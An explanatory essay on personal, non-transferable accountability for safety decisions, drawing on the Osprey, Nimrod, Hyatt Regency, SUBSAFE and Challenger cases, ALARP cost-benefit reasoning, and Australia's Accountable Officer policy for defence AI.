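# Personal, Non-Transferable Accountability for Safety Decisions in Military and Industrial Systems

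## Responsibility, accountability and liability in safety decisions

Personal, non-transferable accountability means that a named person who approves a safety decision answers for it and cannot pass that accountability to a subordinate, a committee, a contractor or a machine. The British armed forces include a version of this principle in their safety rules. Industry also has to settle who is accountable wherever one person's approval exposes others to danger, and automated systems that recommend a repair, a shutdown or a target have made this harder.

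In an ordinary case, an engineer inspecting a military transport aircraft reports that a gear in its gearbox may have a flaw in the steel. A manager recommends that the aircraft keep flying, with more frequent checks, until new gears arrive. An officer signs the release. The officer is the signer, the named person whose approval allows a system to be used or an action to go ahead.

The example is invented, but it closely resembles the case of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Cracked gears in its gearboxes have failed catastrophically three times, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and GAO Reports Fault Material Issues, Poor Coordination Between Services* (2025). In March 2024 the programme office formally accepted the risk from impurities in the gear steel. It also changed procedures, made the landing criteria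 more cautious and began redesigning the gearbox.

### Four terms

Responsibility means having a task or duty. In the example, the engineer had to inspect and report honestly, the manager had to give sound advice, and the officer had to understand the report and the advice before signing. People can share responsibility and hand parts of it to others. Authority is the power to allow or forbid, and only the officer had the authority to release or ground the aircraft.

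Accountability means being the person who must explain and answer for a decision and its outcome, and who may face consequences for it. The officer is accountable for the release, while the engineer and the manager are accountable for the report and the advice. Liability is exposure to a legal penalty or to paying compensation, and it may fall on someone else, such as the gear's manufacturer or the state.

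Official definitions separate these ideas less clearly. The Ministry of Defence (MOD)'s *Management of health and safety in defence* defines an accountable person as one who is liable and holds responsibility for managing risk, which combines three of the four ideas. The Military Aviation Authority (MAA), which regulates British military flying, comes closer to separating them. Its draft glossary, issued for consultation (MAA, 2026), defines responsibility as what a job or a legal obligation requires of someone, and adds that this "does not include the legal Accountability for Risk to Life". But the same entry also counts the ability to take decisions without authorisation as responsibility, when it is really authority.

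Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of government, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, court, parliament or journalist. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. All of these elements are required. An officer who files the signed release in a public archive has been open about it, but Bovens would not call the officer accountable if no particular person or body can demand an explanation.

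Bovens says "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because many ombudsmen obtain redress without any formal power to punish, and bad publicity can end an official's career without a verdict. A person can therefore be accountable without ever being liable. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, even if none follow in a given case.

### Answering before and answering after

Bovens regards accountability as retrospective by nature, although he allows that it also serves prevention. In safety work, a signer may have to account for a decision both before an accident, to help prevent it, and after one.

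Answering beforehand means accepting a risk. Before the aircraft flies, the officer declares that he or she knows about the gear, has reduced the danger as far as the rules demand and judges the flight worth the remaining risk. The officer can still refuse, ask for more tests or refer the matter to someone more senior, who then takes on the risk. Under the British Ministry of Defence's *SMP07. Risk and ALARP Evaluation*, staff use the assessment of a risk to decide which level of management has to accept it.

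Answering for a safety decision means explaining a loss to an inquiry, a court or a family. By then everyone knows the outcome, which can mislead them about how well the decision was made. An officer who decided carefully may have to account for a death, while one who decided recklessly may never be questioned because the equipment happened to hold. It is therefore fairer to judge the signer by what they knew and weighed at the time, and the record of the acceptance is the best evidence of that.

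The officer accepts what the British military calls risk to life, the chance that an activity kills or seriously harms someone. The official definitions are narrower and differ from each other. The MOD reserves the term for activities with a "high probability" of a fatality, while the MAA's draft combines the probability of a harmful event with its severity, specifically loss of life. A gearbox failure that is very unlikely on any one flight but would kill everyone aboard is plainly a risk to life under the MAA's definition, but not under a literal reading of the MOD's.

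### The safety case

For complex equipment, a signer usually relies on a safety case rather than a single engineer's report. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Both the use and the setting matter, because an argument that covers an aircraft on training flights at home may not hold for the same aircraft when it is decades older and refuelling in the air over a war zone.

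The best-known failure of a British safety case involved an RAF Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after leaking fuel met a hot pipe. All 14 people aboard died. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the review of the loss, recalls that the aircraft's original manufacturers had written its safety case and that officials signed it off during a slide presentation on a warm afternoon. About 40% of the risks were still open or poorly mitigated, including the one that led to the fire.

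Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable when used properly. He wanted them renamed "risk cases", because authors who set out to show that an aircraft is safe tend to conclude that it is. In his view, the document should support decisions, above all decisions to accept a risk or to spend money on reducing it.

### As low as reasonably practicable

No aircraft or chemical plant is free of risk, so a signer needs a rule for when a risk is low enough to accept. The British rule is that the risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Duty holders, the people whom British defence appoints by name to answer for risk to life, must also judge it tolerable. The Court of Appeal set out what "reasonably practicable" means in a 1949 case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that this was a personal-injury claim, not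 a criminal case. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, and may leave a precaution out only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Bampton (2025), in a talk on the test, notes that the owner has to make this computation before the accident, though a court may examine it afterwards.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives two extreme cases in *ALARP "at a glance"*. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not. The comparison favours safety, since an employer may have to take a precaution even when it costs more than it is worth in money.

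For cases in between, HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through an example. A chemical plant will run for another 25 years, and analysts put the chance of a major explosion at 1 in 100,000 a year. They value removing that risk by multiplying together the number of people harmed, the money value of each harm, the yearly chance of an explosion and the number of years. The example uses money values from 2003.

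| Harm | People | Value per person | Benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

The total is small beside 20 deaths because the explosion has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of happening in the plant's remaining life. HSE then multiplies the total by a "disproportion factor", which expresses how far cost may exceed benefit before the two are grossly disproportionate. With a factor of 10, about the highest HSE thinks likely here, the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* now puts a fatal injury at £2,264,000, which raises the first row of the table to £11,320.

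The calculation depends heavily on judgement. HSE has no formula for the factor. Its nuclear inspectors have used starting values of 3 for risks to workers and 2 to 10 for risks to the public, depending on how high the risk is. A factor of 3 would cut the ceiling to about £28,000. The estimated chance of an explosion matters just as much, and HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If the true chance were three times higher, the ceiling would rise from £93,000 to nearly £280,000, and the company would have to install a £150,000 protective system that it could have refused on the first estimate. The choice of these figures is a large part of what a signer answers for. HSE does not allow an employer to use them to escape established good practice or to justify an intolerable risk.

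HSE says that a risk that meets the test of being as low as reasonably practicable will still sometimes cause harm. An accident is therefore a reason to ask the signer for an explanation, but it does not by itself prove that the signer was wrong.

### Human in the loop, human on the loop

Software now does some of the work in many such decisions that the engineer did in the example. Suppose a program reads vibration data from the gearbox and rates each aircraft fit or unfit to fly. If no aircraft can leave until the officer approves the rating, the officer is a "human in the loop". If the program releases aircraft by itself while the officer watches and can step in, the officer is a "human on the loop".

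The same vocabulary is common in debates about weapons. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces one influential version to a 2012 report by the campaign group Human Rights Watch. In that report, a weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop selects targets and delivers force under an operator who can override it, and one with the human out of the loop acts without any human input.

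DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to drop these terms, and two of his objections concern accountability. The first is that the label depends on how the process is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is only keeping a distance from the vehicle in front. The second, more serious objection is that the terms set no minimum for what the human has to do. An officer who approves 40 ratings in a minute is in the loop just as much as one who spends an afternoon on a single gearbox. Neither label is enough to determine whether the officer can fairly answer for the result. Some writers speak of a responsibility gap when an automated system causes a harm for which no person can fairly be blamed.

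### Why the question arises

In military and industrial systems, the people who make safety decisions are rarely the people those decisions endanger. HSE's current figures give a rough measure of this for industry. They put the cost of a workplace death at £2,264,000, of which employers bear about £111,000, or 5%. The person who dies and their family bear nearly all the rest. Haddon-Cave found that nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped write the aircraft's safety case, and that very few there knew it existed. The Aviationist reports that the US Navy's air systems command faulted the Osprey programme office for being slow to tell the aircraft's users about safety problems.

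One exception is British military flying, where a member of the aircrew signs for the aircraft before a sortie and may then command it in the air. But that signature follows many decisions by people who stay on the ground.

Accountability is also hard to assign because the line of responsibility is long. Reed, in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, an essay on lethal autonomous weapon systems, observes that the decisions that shape how such a weapon behaves run from procurement and design to the review after a mission. They also stretch over years. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) looked at 28 unresolved serious and medium risks in the Osprey and found that their median age was about nine years. Few officers hold one post for that long, so several people in turn may have owned the same risk.

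This raises three questions: who answers for a decision to which many people contributed; when it is fair to make that person answer, given what they knew, how much time they had and whether they could realistically refuse; and whether making someone answer leaves anyone safer. The Osprey programme gives grounds to doubt that it does. The programme had a formal procedure for assessing and accepting risks, yet the Navy's review, quoted by The Air Current, counted 12 unresolved risks in a single category. Six of those risks had already occurred, in 74 in-flight events, three of which had catastrophic outcomes.

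## Why accountability stays with a person who delegates

The officer who releases an aircraft rarely does all the work that the release depends on. A deputy may have checked the engineer's report, a contractor may have written the safety case, and a program may have rated the gearbox. The principle of personal, non-transferable accountability consists of four claims. Accountability belongs to a named person, not to an office, a committee or a company. It survives delegation, so an officer who asks a deputy to do the checking still answers for the release. It is not reduced by sharing, so the first signer remains fully accountable after a second person signs. It cannot pass to a machine, however much of the work the machine does.

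An organisation can adopt some of these claims without the others. A company whose board must approve every plant restart may hold the board accountable for whatever managers do on its behalf, but no named person is then accountable for the restart. A ministry might name an officer but excuse that officer whenever the software is wrong.

None of the claims implies that the officer is guilty of every mistake a subordinate makes. If the deputy reads a 3-millimetre crack as 0.3 millimetres, the deputy is accountable for the misreading, while the officer is accountable for the release and must explain why that deputy did the checking and why nobody took a second reading, though there may be a good explanation.

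### Rickover's statement

The best-known wording of the principle comes from Admiral Hyman Rickover, the engineer who ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme for more than thirty years. Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*, a history of the site where the Navy trained many of its reactor crews, quotes his statement in full. Rickover said that responsibility can exist only in one person, and added, "You may share it with others, but your portion is not diminished." In his view, a person who delegates responsibility, disclaims it or fails to notice it still has it. Rickover uses the word "responsibility", but he is describing accountability, because he accepts that people can delegate the work but not that they can delegate having to answer for it.

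In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter on military artificial intelligence, Filler traces the statement to page 366 of the record of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's hearing on radiation safety of 12–15 June 1961. The American Nuclear Society's *Caught in the Leadership Paradox* also places it in testimony to Congress that year.

Rickover seems to contradict it in later testimony. Two months after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he told a House subcommittee that shared responsibility "really means that no one is responsible" (*Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*, 1979). He said it reminded him of a cartoon of the Tweed Ring, a corrupt circle of New York politicians, in which each man points a thumb at his neighbour.

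The two statements concern different ways of sharing. In 1979 Rickover complained about programmes in which five or six admirals each ran a separate piece, such as research, construction or repair. Each could truthfully say that a failure lay in someone else's piece, or in the gap between two pieces. Two officers who must both approve the same reactor start-up have no such excuse. The opening words of the 1961 statement are still awkward, because if responsibility can exist only in one individual, there is nothing to share. The most sensible reading is that several people can each have their own responsibility, but a group as such has none.

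Rickover's remedy was a single post covering both the Navy's part of the work and that of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then controlled nuclear technology. By 1979 he answered for 153 reactors, and more than 1,300 businesses made equipment for the programme, so he had to delegate nearly all of the work. He reported that no naval reactor had had an accident in 26 years. He warned the subcommittee against picking out any one element of his programme as the key, and he put just as much weight on cautious design and training as on personal accountability, so the principle alone may not explain that record.

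### Ten signers, one decision

Suppose an aircraft's release form needs ten signatures, and the aircraft crashes because of a cracked gear that all ten signers knew about. If a fixed amount of blame is split equally among them, each carries a tenth. Ten more signers would cut each share to a twentieth, so anyone nervous about a decision would have a good reason to invite colleagues to sign.

If each signer answers for the whole decision, a tenth signature adds another accountable person without reducing the accountability of the other nine. Accountability does not have to be divided into shares that total 100 per cent. Bovens treats it as a relationship, and an inquiry can have that relationship with ten people as fully as with one.

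Because the form needed all ten signatures, any signer could have prevented the flight by refusing, which is a reason to hold each of them fully accountable. That reason would not apply if six signatures were enough and all ten people signed, since the aircraft would still have flown if any one of them had refused. If accountability depended on changing the outcome, nobody would answer for that decision. It makes more sense to hold each person accountable for approving the flight, since each could have refused whatever the others did.

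Everyone who signs off a safety decision can be fully accountable for it without being equally to blame. One signer may have studied the file and judged badly, another may never have opened it, and a third may have relied on a figure that the manufacturer had falsified. All three owe an inquiry a complete account, but the inquiry might criticise the first signer's judgement, recommend dismissing the second and clear the third.

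How carefully people check also depends on whether they split the consequences or each bear them in full. Suppose a proper check takes a day and would catch any flaw, one report in 20 conceals a flaw, and a signer would give up 100 days' work to avoid the consequences of a bad release. Someone who signs alone without checking expects to lose 100 ÷ 20, or five days, so a one-day check is worth doing. If ten signers split the consequences equally, each expects to lose only half a day, and none has a selfish reason to check. If each bears the consequences in full, the expected loss is again five days, but a signer who expects nine colleagues to find any flaw may still skip the check.

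### Money, blame and punishment

Under joint and several liability, courts in many countries hold each of several wrongdoers who cause a single loss liable for all of it. If ten firms negligently cause a loss of £1 million, the victim can demand £1 million from any one of them, and an eleventh firm would not lower what the others owe. But the victim can recover the money only once, so after one firm has paid in full, the other nine owe the victim nothing.

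In England and Wales, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 then allows the firm that paid to claim from each of the others whatever contribution a court finds just and equitable. If all ten were equally at fault, each bears £100,000. Each wrongdoer is therefore liable to the victim for the whole loss, but the wrongdoers divide that loss among themselves. Full liability matters most when some of them cannot pay. If eight of the ten firms are bankrupt, the victim still collects £1 million, and the two solvent firms bear £500,000 each. If each firm owed only its own tenth, the victim would get £200,000. Many American states have limited or abolished full liability because it can make a rich defendant who was only slightly careless pay for everyone else.

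Punishing one offender does not discharge the others, whereas a single payment of £1 million makes good a £1 million loss and leaves nothing more to recover. If ten people carry out a robbery that a judge thinks deserves ten years, the judge does not sentence them to a year each, and nine of them do not go free once the tenth has served a full term. Sentences vary with each person's part in the crime, but having more offenders does not shorten them. English sentencing guidelines treat offending in a group as an aggravating factor.

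Each person who signs an approval must explain their own decision, because no one else can account for what they read and why they approved. One signer's explanation to an inquiry does not show what the next signer read. Financial liability is easy to transfer, since an insurer or employer can pay a signer's damages, but an engineer who has sealed a drawing must still defend it after the firm's insurer has settled the claim.

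### Australia's Accountable Officer

Australia has turned most of this into policy for its armed forces. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, dated 2025 but published in March 2026, covers all of the department's AI, in offices as well as in weapons, from research to decommissioning. Every AI-enabled function must have "an identifiable Defence official", called the Accountable Officer, who is accountable for what the function does and what results.

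If the department is buying a program that identifies military vehicles in drone footage, the Accountable Officer during the purchase might be a manager in charge of that class of equipment. She can delegate testing to a laboratory and user training to a school, as long as she documents both. Her own accountability stays the same, although the laboratory's staff answer for the tests they ran. She has to choose how humans will control the program, for instance by keeping a human in the loop, and make sure that users are trained to do it. She also has to record and accept the program's risks and limitations, such as a tendency to mistake buses for troop carriers after dark. If that error later has terrible results, she is still accountable, because under the policy nobody can transfer accountability to a technology.

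When the program enters service, another officer replaces her. She must first tell her successor about the risks, limitations and controls, and the department must document the change. She remains accountable for the decisions she made.

The weakest claim is that accountability is personal. The policy's examples of Accountable Officers are posts, such as "design authorities", so an investigator may have to work out who held the post on a given date. British duty holders, by contrast, are appointed by name.

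A broader criticism is that policies like this one give little detail on implementation. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that governments will face legal, technical and practical obstacles if they try to carry out their stated AI policies with existing tools. Current software protocols can establish that an AI agent (a program that acts without a human approving each step) exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it the authority. Blycha and colleagues are promoting their own remedy, a register that ties each AI system to a legal person, together with legal terms that software applies while the system runs.

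The Australian text has gaps whether or not one accepts that remedy. It sets no standard for how well an officer must understand a program before accepting its risks, no minimum period for a handover and no penalty for an officer who ignores the rules. It lists parliamentary committees, auditors and inspectors that oversee the department as a whole, but no forum that an individual Accountable Officer must appear before, so the officer's accountability is incomplete by Bovens's definition. The department could fairly reply that a short policy statement is the wrong place for procedures, and it does promise to strengthen existing controls or create new ones as needed.

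### Handover and inherited defects

When one officer replaces another, the successor takes over the post and its authority, but the first officer stays accountable for her past decisions. The Australian Department of Defence calls this change a "transfer of accountability", which is consistent with the principle if the phrase covers only future decisions. If the first officer accepted the program's night-time errors in March and her successor takes over in September, she remains permanently accountable for that acceptance, while he becomes accountable for decisions from then on, including any decision to leave the program in use.

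Delegation is different because the person who delegates keeps control. In April the first officer could have taken the testing back from the laboratory or refused its results, so she is accountable for what she let it do. By October she had no power over the program, so it would be unfair to hold her accountable for others' decisions about it that month, except to the extent that her own earlier decisions shaped them.

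An inherited defect tests this division well. Suppose the program mistakes a bus for a troop carrier in December and people die. If the first officer had told her successor about the problem, both are accountable, because she accepted it and he kept using the program. He cannot say the risk was hers, since he had three months to withdraw the program or restrict it to daylight. If she hid the problem, she answers for the concealment as well, and he answers for missing the problem only if a competent successor would have found it. If neither of them knew, each is accountable for how well they checked the program for defects.

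The division works less well when the accident happens on the successor's second day. He has formal authority but has not had time to read the file, and his predecessor can no longer intervene. Holding him fully accountable for that day would be unrealistic. It would help if the two officers' terms overlapped, or if the successor could refuse the post or suspend the program until he had reviewed it. The Australian duty to communicate risks before the change gives him the information but does not guarantee him time to test it.

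Rickover thought that frequent changes of post made accountability impossible. Acquisition Talk's *Rickover's concept of accountability differs from GAO* (2019) reproduces a passage in which he complains that the Defense Department moves officers every few years, so they can blame their predecessors for problems and leave before the results of their own work appear. Separating accountability for past decisions from accountability for future ones removes both excuses in practice only if someone goes back to question the officer who left, which requires a record of what that officer knew and accepted.

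If an Osprey risk stays open for nine years, about the median, and postings last three years, three successive officers will have been responsible for it. Dividing a fixed amount of blame among them would give each a third. With full accountability, each answers for leaving the risk open for three years, and the last officer is no less accountable because two predecessors did the same. That officer may even have the most to explain, because they had the longest record of warnings to read.

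### Convention or moral fact

The main objection is that this account presents a convention as a moral fact. Rickover says that nobody can shed responsibility, but institutions decide every day who will answer for what, and they could decide otherwise. Legislatures have abolished joint and several liability where they disliked its results. Safety rules define "delegation" as giving away a task while remaining accountable, so the definition already assumes that accountability stays with the person who delegates. Filler's example of a ship's captain supports the objection more than he intends. The captain is asleep in her cabin when a negligent collision occurs, and the navy removes her from command because its regulations make her responsibility absolute, but another navy could have written different regulations.

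Much of the objection is correct. Institutions choose which official answers for a drone program, how many people must sign a release, and whether someone must answer for a mistake that no amount of care would have prevented. Command responsibility, under which a commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, is also a rule that people made. It is reasonable to judge such rules by their effects, but they can still create real obligations, much as it is wrong to drive on the right in a country that has settled on the left.

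One part of the principle does not depend on any institution. Choosing to delegate is itself a decision, and no later agreement can change who made it. Someone who promises to look after a neighbour's child, and then asks a friend to do it, has still made the promise. If the child comes to harm, the parents are entitled to ask that person why the friend seemed suitable and what the friend had been told, and saying that the job had passed to the friend does not answer them.

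This also better explains the case of the sleeping captain. Filler says navies remove leaders who have not built organisations that can act responsibly without constant supervision, rather than punishing leaders for every failure. On this view, the captain is accountable for what she did while awake, such as how she trained the crew and whom she put on watch. If she did this well and the collision happened anyway, only the convention supports removing her. A navy might have good reasons to keep the convention, but it could not honestly tell her she had done wrong.

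A program can print reasons for its output, but nobody has shown that switching it off would be a consequence for it in the way that dismissal is for an officer. There is therefore a solid case against letting an officer name a program as the one who answers for a decision. It does not follow that a human can fairly be blamed for every harm a program causes. Filler comes close to saying so, since he attributes any gap in accountability to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. He argues that commanders may not use a system whose behaviour they cannot reliably understand in the setting at hand, so whoever authorised an unpredictable one is at fault. This argument is convincing when tests would have exposed the unpredictability, but much less so when an officer commissioned sound tests, read the results and approved a program with a flaw that none of the tests could have revealed.

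## What a signature commits the signer to

People sign safety documents for three purposes. An inspector may attest that something is true, for instance that a gear has no crack longer than a millimetre. A commander may authorise an action, such as a flight. A duty holder may accept the remaining risk. After an accident, the people who signed a form may disagree about what they agreed to.

Attestation, authorisation and risk acceptance can each go wrong separately. An attestation may be false, or it may happen to be true although the signer had no grounds for it. An authorisation is invalid if the signer lacked the authority to give it. A signer who accepts a risk may have the facts right and full authority, but still judge the risk badly.

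Many forms have only a line marked "approved". Suppose the officer in the gearbox example signs there, beneath the engineer's report, and the aircraft crashes. She can tell the inquiry she only confirmed that the report was complete and that the right people had filled it in. The engineer can say he only reported a flaw and left the decision to her. If the form fits both accounts, nobody accepted the risk, although the aircraft could not have flown without both signatures. The ambiguity can also hurt junior staff, because an inquiry may treat an inspector who truthfully recorded a measurement as having approved the flight.

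### The engineer's seal and the Hyatt Regency

American states license professional engineers, who put a personal seal on the drawings they are responsible for. On 17 July 1981, two walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. The structural drawings carried the seal of Jack Gillum, president of the structural engineering firm. Daniel Duncan ran the project under him. Missouri's licensing board revoked both men's licences and the firm's certificate, and the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the decision in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988).

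One walkway hung directly above the other. In the original design, steel rods ran from the ceiling down through both, so each walkway passed its own weight straight to the rods. Havens, the company making the steelwork, had trouble fabricating this and proposed two sets of rods, one to hold the upper walkway and another to hang the lower walkway from the upper one. The joints on the upper walkway then had to carry both walkways, which doubled their load. Those joints failed, and no others could take over the load. Even the original design had not met the city's building code.

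Duncan approved the change. When a technician at his firm asked about it, he said it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". An architect also asked him, and the court concluded that he had vouched for the new arrangement's safety. It also inferred that he had never done the calculations needed to know whether the arrangement was safe.

The engineers argued that fabricators customarily design such joints. Duncan testified that he had meant Havens to do so, but Havens had taken the drawings to show a finished design. The court held that custom was no defence. Under Missouri's statute, an engineer who seals any drawing for a project is responsible for the whole engineering project unless he attaches a sealed statement disclaiming the other documents, which Gillum had not done. The state did not require fabricators' employees to hold licences, and the court found it inconceivable that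 legislators meant to relieve licensed engineers of responsibility for decisions by people outside the licensing system. It called the engineer's duty "non-delegable", meaning that Havens could do the design work but the engineer who sealed the drawings stayed accountable for it.

This rule resolves ambiguous signatures by making an engineer who seals a drawing and adds nothing responsible for everything. An engineer who wants a narrower commitment must state it in writing beforehand, while the owner can still hire someone to cover the gap. A later version of the statute, *Section 327.411* of the Missouri Revised Statutes, keeps the option to disclaim.

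An engineer who seals a drawing also attests to having prepared, supervised or reviewed it. At the time of the Hyatt case, Missouri made it a misdemeanour for engineers to seal plans that they had not prepared or had under their "immediate personal supervision". The Supreme Court of Missouri, in *Bruce F. Bird, P.E., Respondent v. Missouri Board of Architects*, later considered an engineer who had sealed plans drafted largely by an architect. It reversed the decision to discipline him because he had reviewed the plans, changed them to satisfy the city and taken full responsibility for them. A proper review could substitute for supervision. Gillum had neither reviewed a crucial drawing nor made sure that someone else had.

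The court went further than personal accountability requires by letting the board discipline Gillum for Duncan's failings as well as his own. It reasoned that licensing exists to protect the public rather than to punish, and that engineers accept this burden in exchange for the right to practise, though an engineer who loses his livelihood over a colleague's mistake may see little difference. The ruling would be harder to defend if Gillum had checked Duncan's work carefully and missed an error that most engineers would have missed.

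The ruling also concerned the engineers' licences, not compensation. The court said the engineers would have faced discipline even if the walkways had never fallen, because their breach was complete once the unsafe design went into the building with their approval. According to vLex's *Section 13 Alternate Theories of Liability*, plaintiffs still widely cite the case to argue that an engineer's seal by itself creates a duty to them.

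The engineers' worst attestation was separate from the seal. They reported that they had checked the suspended walkways and found them satisfactory, when they had checked only the roof steel. The owner had paid the firm extra to check the design of the entire lobby after part of its roof collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship. If the engineers had checked the walkways, they would have had another chance to find the weak joints while the hotel was still under construction.

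### The Qualified Person

The European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires an expert called a Qualified Person to certify every batch of medicine before the manufacturer can sell it. This person must make sure that the manufacturer made and checked the batch according to the law and the medicine's marketing authorisation, the licence that governs its sale. The Qualified Person records each certification in a register, which inspectors can consult for at least five years.

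*Annex 16* (2015), the European Commission's official guidance on the role of the Qualified Person, lists only three things that this person must ensure personally. The manufacturer's licence must permit the certification, the batch must satisfy any extra national rules, and the register must record the result. Trained staff or outside firms may carry out another 21 tasks, such as confirming test results, auditing suppliers and completing investigations.

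A Qualified Person does more than confirm the paperwork. The standard certificate has the signer certify that "all the manufacturing stages" complied in full, and the signer remains responsible for ensuring that others carry out the 21 tasks. Under the guidance, the signer may rely on the company's quality system only with continuing assurance that the reliance is "well founded", and must know in detail every step for which they take responsibility. A Qualified Person who relies on a laboratory's decision to pass a batch must therefore explain why the laboratory deserved trust.

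The Qualified Person attests that a batch complies and releases it, but has very little power to accept risk. If something unexpected happened during manufacture, the Qualified Person may consider certifying the batch only if it still meets its registered specifications and an assessment concludes that any effect on quality, safety or efficacy is negligible. The company that holds the marketing authorisation has "ultimate responsibility" for the medicine's safety over its lifetime, so it answers for whether a compliant batch is safe.

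Qualified Persons can also divide the work. If one factory presses the tablets and another packs them, the person who certifies the finished batch may take responsibility for everything or share it with a colleague who signs for the pressing. This resembles the arrangement Rickover attacked, in which each official can blame a failure on someone else's part of the work. Annex 16 limits this danger by requiring a written agreement on who answers for what. Whoever certifies the finished batch must still ensure that all necessary steps took place and take account of any deviation elsewhere that could affect compliance.

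The EU's Official Journal published a replacement for the 2001 directive, the current legal basis, on 3 December 2026, according to Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica*. Directive (EU) 2026/2649 enters into force on 23 December, and most of it will apply from December 2028. The existing rules continue until then, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU Pharma Package* (2026). A compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) kept the Qualified Person, who must live and work in the EU, and added duties for medicines made by a company at several decentralised sites. The Qualified Person at the central site would have to audit the others regularly and visit them in person, and the company would have to provide enough resources for the number of sites.

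### SUBSAFE

The nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress what the Navy believes happened. A pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice probably blocked the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the submarine up.

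The Navy had some warning. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last period in the shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on the condition that the tests did not delay the vessel, and found that 14% were substandard. At that rate, about 420 of all the joints would have been substandard.

Two months after the loss, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a certification programme limited to keeping water out of a submarine and recovering if water gets in. Certification requires what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as weld records, test results and the signature of the worker who certifies that the work met requirements. Without this evidence, the Navy will not certify a submarine, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done".

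SUBSAFE separates the purposes of a signature better than the engineer's seal does, by giving them to different people.

| Who signs or approves | What they answer for |
|---|---|
| Worker | Attests that the work met the requirements |
| Contractor and government supervisor | Attest formally that the work complied |
| Technical authority | Accepts the risk of any departure from the requirements |
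| Certifying official | Authorises sea trials |

The technical authority is a named expert with formal power over one area, such as a submarine's hull. This expert works in a separate organisation from the programme manager, who answers for cost and schedule. A manager who is running late therefore cannot decide alone to accept a sub-standard joint. Before the certifying official approves sea trials, the officials involved must discuss and resolve any dissent, and a second review follows before the submarine enters unrestricted service.

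A rear admiral quoted by NAVSEA, the Navy command that runs the programme, said that to certify means "to guarantee as meeting a standard". This is a strong guarantee, but someone else may have to answer for whether the standard is good enough.

Sullivan counted 16 American submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, one every three years. Between then and his testimony, the Navy lost only USS Scorpion, in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Norfolk Naval Shipyard (2026) confirmed in April that the Navy has still never lost a certified submarine. At the old rate, it would have lost about 21 submarines in the 63 years since Thresher. But submarine design and training also changed over those decades, and SUBSAFE includes audits and control of materials as well as signatures, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from making people sign.

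Signed evidence can also be false. From 1985 to 2017, the director of metallurgy at a Tacoma foundry falsified strength and toughness results for steel used in Navy submarines. The Day's *Metallurgist admits faking steel-test results for Navy subs* reports that she did so for at least 240 productions of steel, about half of what the foundry made for the Navy. The steel was meant for 30 submarines, according to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022), and a judge sentenced her to 30 months in prison. No one alleged that a hull had failed. The fraud came to light when another laboratory employee noticed altered test cards, according to Kent Reporter's *Auburn woman pleads guilty to defrauding U.S. government*. The paperwork looked like objective evidence for 32 years, and only someone who compared the records or retested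 the steel could have known it was false.

Sullivan also said that reviews in the mid-1980s found that past success had made SUBSAFE staff complacent and that they had begun to treat its standards as goals rather than requirements. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 made those reviews more urgent.

### Challenger and the right to refuse

On the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, recommended waiting for warmer weather. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints and let hot gas escape. NASA managers disputed the evidence. Thiokol's managers then discussed it privately and reversed the recommendation, and NASA asked for the new recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, declined to sign it. Joe Kilminster,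 a vice president in Utah, signed instead. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

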